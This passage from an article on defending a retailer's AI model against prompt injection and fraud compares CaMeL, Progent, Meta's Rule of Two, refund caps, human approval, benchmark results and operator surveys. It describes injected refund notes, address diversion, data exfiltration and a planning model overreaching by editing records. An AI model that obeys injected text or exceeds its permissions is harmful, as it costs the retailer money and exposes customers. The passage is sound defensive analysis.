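1. An employee asks for a summary of the overnight emails. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the emails, summarises them and shows the result.
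2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the summaries.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the retailer's policy.

The false refund note in the toaster email reaches only the second model. The program contains no refund step, and nothing in the email can add one. The tags deal with a subtler attack, which changes the data but not the plan. If the employee had asked the assistant to send a replacement to the address in the email, the tag would show that the address came from an outsider, and the interpreter could require approval.

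*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) used an open-weight Gemma 4 model to test another design that gives untrusted text no authority. The design stopped 94% of fixed prompt injections from affecting the output, and no adaptive attacker managed to authorise an action.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the customer's details, so it has to ask for confirmation before it books or pays for anything. It also isn't allowed to visit web addresses it constructed itself,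 because an address can carry stolen data.

CaMeL and Progent treat the user as trusted and the documents as suspect, but in the retailer's chat window the user may be trying to commit fraud. A customer who asks for a refund on an unbroken kettle is giving the planning model an instruction that these designs treat as legitimate. The designs also don't necessarily prevent overreach. A planning model told to "clear the overnight complaints" could write a program that edits return records, even with no hostile text involved. Meta says its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The retailer needs permissions and caps in the refund code itself to address both problems.

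### Which of the retailer's losses have a ceiling

Suppose the retailer lets the assistant refund items under $40 without a return, because postage would cost more than the goods, and caps these refunds at $1,000 a day in total. All other refunds need a return that the warehouse has logged. The figures are invented, but the most the retailer can lose on refunds without a return is then easy to calculate:

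maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If an employee reviews the refunds every Monday, the most that can be lost between reviews is $7,000, regardless of which model is running or how skilled the attacker is. A daily review would reduce that to $1,000. A filter can't guarantee a maximum loss, because it does nothing to limit the damage from an attack it misses.

| What could go wrong | Limit outside the model | What can still happen |
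|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds | The refund code applies the caps and reads a warehouse log that the assistant can't edit | A patient cheat collects small refunds under the cap |
| A stranger receives a customer's record | The mail tool sends only to the address on the customer's account, and a firewall blocks other destinations | A customer receives a message that makes no sense |
| A thief diverts a parcel | The customer has to confirm a new delivery address through a link | Honest customers find this tedious |
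| An employee reads a distorted summary | None, although the inbox session has no refund or mail tools | The employee makes a bad decision |
| The assistant is abusive or misstates a warranty | None, so the retailer relies on filters | A customer posts the reply online |

The mail restriction in the second row has to cover recipient addresses as well as servers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still leak data in a plausible message, even if a firewall blocks everything else. Limits on tools don't address the last two rows, because text can do damage without any tool call. Filters remain the main defence there, despite their false alarms.

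Operators can also require human approval for whatever the caps don't cover. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: the agent pauses before each consequential action, a person reviews the result afterwards, or the agent pauses only for actions that look risky, such as those that can't be undone. Asking for approval of everything soon becomes counterproductive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommends matching approval to an action's risk and reversibility.

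The rarity of fraud is a problem for human approvers as well as for filters. If one request in 500 is fraudulent, an employee will see 499 legitimate requests for each fraudulent one, and may well approve that one too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight needs. The retailer would do better to send an employee five large refunds a day for approval, with the warehouse log alongside, than two hundred small ones.

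### What the controls cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's published drawbacks look modest. Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Someone also has to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a small, one-time job for the operator.

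Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in completed tasks. CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models they tried. The planning model has the difficult job of writing a correct program without seeing the data. A retailer that chose a small open-weight model to save money might therefore see a larger drop than the one measured with o3.

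The AutoDojo results include a set of shopping tasks, which are the closest to the retailer's business. Six defences were tested on these tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but CaMeL was not one of them. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE limit what the agent can do, and the other three filter text. DRIFT holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request, while ROPE accepts sensitive details, such as a payee, only if they trace back to the user.

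| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 28.9% | 40.6% |
| PIGuard | 40% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
| DataFilter | 20% | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | 10% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| ROPE | 35% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Progent and the Protect AI filter blocked attacks largely by stopping the agent from completing its tasks. On AgentDojo's simpler tasks, Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, so the loss depends heavily on the type of task. ROPE did best, cutting attack success to a ninth of its original rate without lowering task completion, but Ma is also ROPE's lead developer. The completion rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 tasks, so PIGuard's apparent improvement over no defence is probably one task. An agent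 that completes only 35% of its tasks is too unreliable for a shop anyway.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports more discouraging results. It adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to command-line agents, and neither clearly improved security. Progent also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the paper measured this. The paper cautions that these findings apply to its own adaptations. A command line can do almost anything, so a rule that permits its use may also permit most attacks, and command-line agents are perhaps the wrong place to test narrow permissions.

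The retailer's assistant is easier to secure than the agents in any of these benchmarks because it uses a handful of tools for the same jobs every day. A programmer can write its rules by hand, so the system doesn't need to generate a new policy for each request. A cap on refunds doesn't stop the assistant from completing any task until someone reaches the cap. The designs with greater drawbacks are for agents that must handle open-ended requests, and the retailer can choose not to build such an agent.

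### What a provider has that one operator lacks

Operators cannot buy some of the defences that providers use. Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers out of their comparison because Anthropic runs them around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. Open-weight models also lack central monitoring and quick repairs, according to Jaiswal and colleagues.

Central monitoring is the harder of the two to replace. Suppose an attacker tries the same new jailbreak once on each of 1,000 companies. If they all rent a model from one provider, the provider can work out what the messages have in common after the first few dozen and block the rest. If each company runs its own model, each sees one strange message and learns nothing from it. A provider can also use the real attacks it sees to train better filters.

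A single operator can regain part of this view, but only by paying for it or getting it late. A company that sells filtering as a service may see attacks on many customers, and so may a hosting company that runs open-weight models for others, like the one Airbnb uses. Published collections of attacks, such as Gray Swan's, also help.

A provider's account bans do little to protect a retailer from dishonest shoppers, because the provider can normally close only the retailer's account. Shoppers have accounts with the retailer, so the retailer has to ban dishonest ones itself, whether it rents or hosts its model. It is arguably better placed to do this than any provider, since it knows the shopper's payment card and delivery address, which are harder for a thief to replace than an email address. Provider bans work mainly against people who use the model directly, for example to write malware.

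Slower repair is a disadvantage, since the retailer has to fine-tune and test each new version of the model before using it. Caps and permissions matter most during that wait, because they still work while the model is vulnerable.

### How many operators use such controls

Surveys suggest that many companies have some controls but few have the strong ones. Georgian, an investment firm, surveyed 252 technical decision makers, and 75% reported using human approval gates. Only 29% had written their policies as code that a machine enforces, the least common guardrail in the survey. This is nearly the opposite of what the retailer needs, because code limits how much can be lost, while human reviewers get tired and an attacker can take advantage of that.

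Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope publishes, gives a bleaker picture. Only 23% of organisations said they enforce AI security at the point of action, 31% rely mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, and 11% have nothing in place. In the same report, 91% find out what an agent did only after it has acted. That is hard to reconcile with Georgian's 75%, unless most approval gates cover only a few actions. Netskope would benefit if readers found the numbers alarming.

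Other surveys report figures in between. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of organisations review their agents' permissions, but 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about. Reviewers can't check the permissions of an agent they don't know exists. Deloitte, which sells consulting in this area, reports that about 80% of organisations lack mature controls for agents. In a Ponemon survey that ASIS International summarised, 43% of respondents said their organisation lacked proper controls.

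About half of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they restrict an agent before it starts, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time.

Companies may compensate by keeping their agents simple. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 in-depth interviews. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites that study's finding that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. Limiting steps is crude, but it works with any model. However, the study is a year old, and agents now run for much longer.

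None of these published figures separates companies that host their own models from those that rent them, so they can't show whether Maor and Montgomery are right that operators of open-weight models are especially careless.
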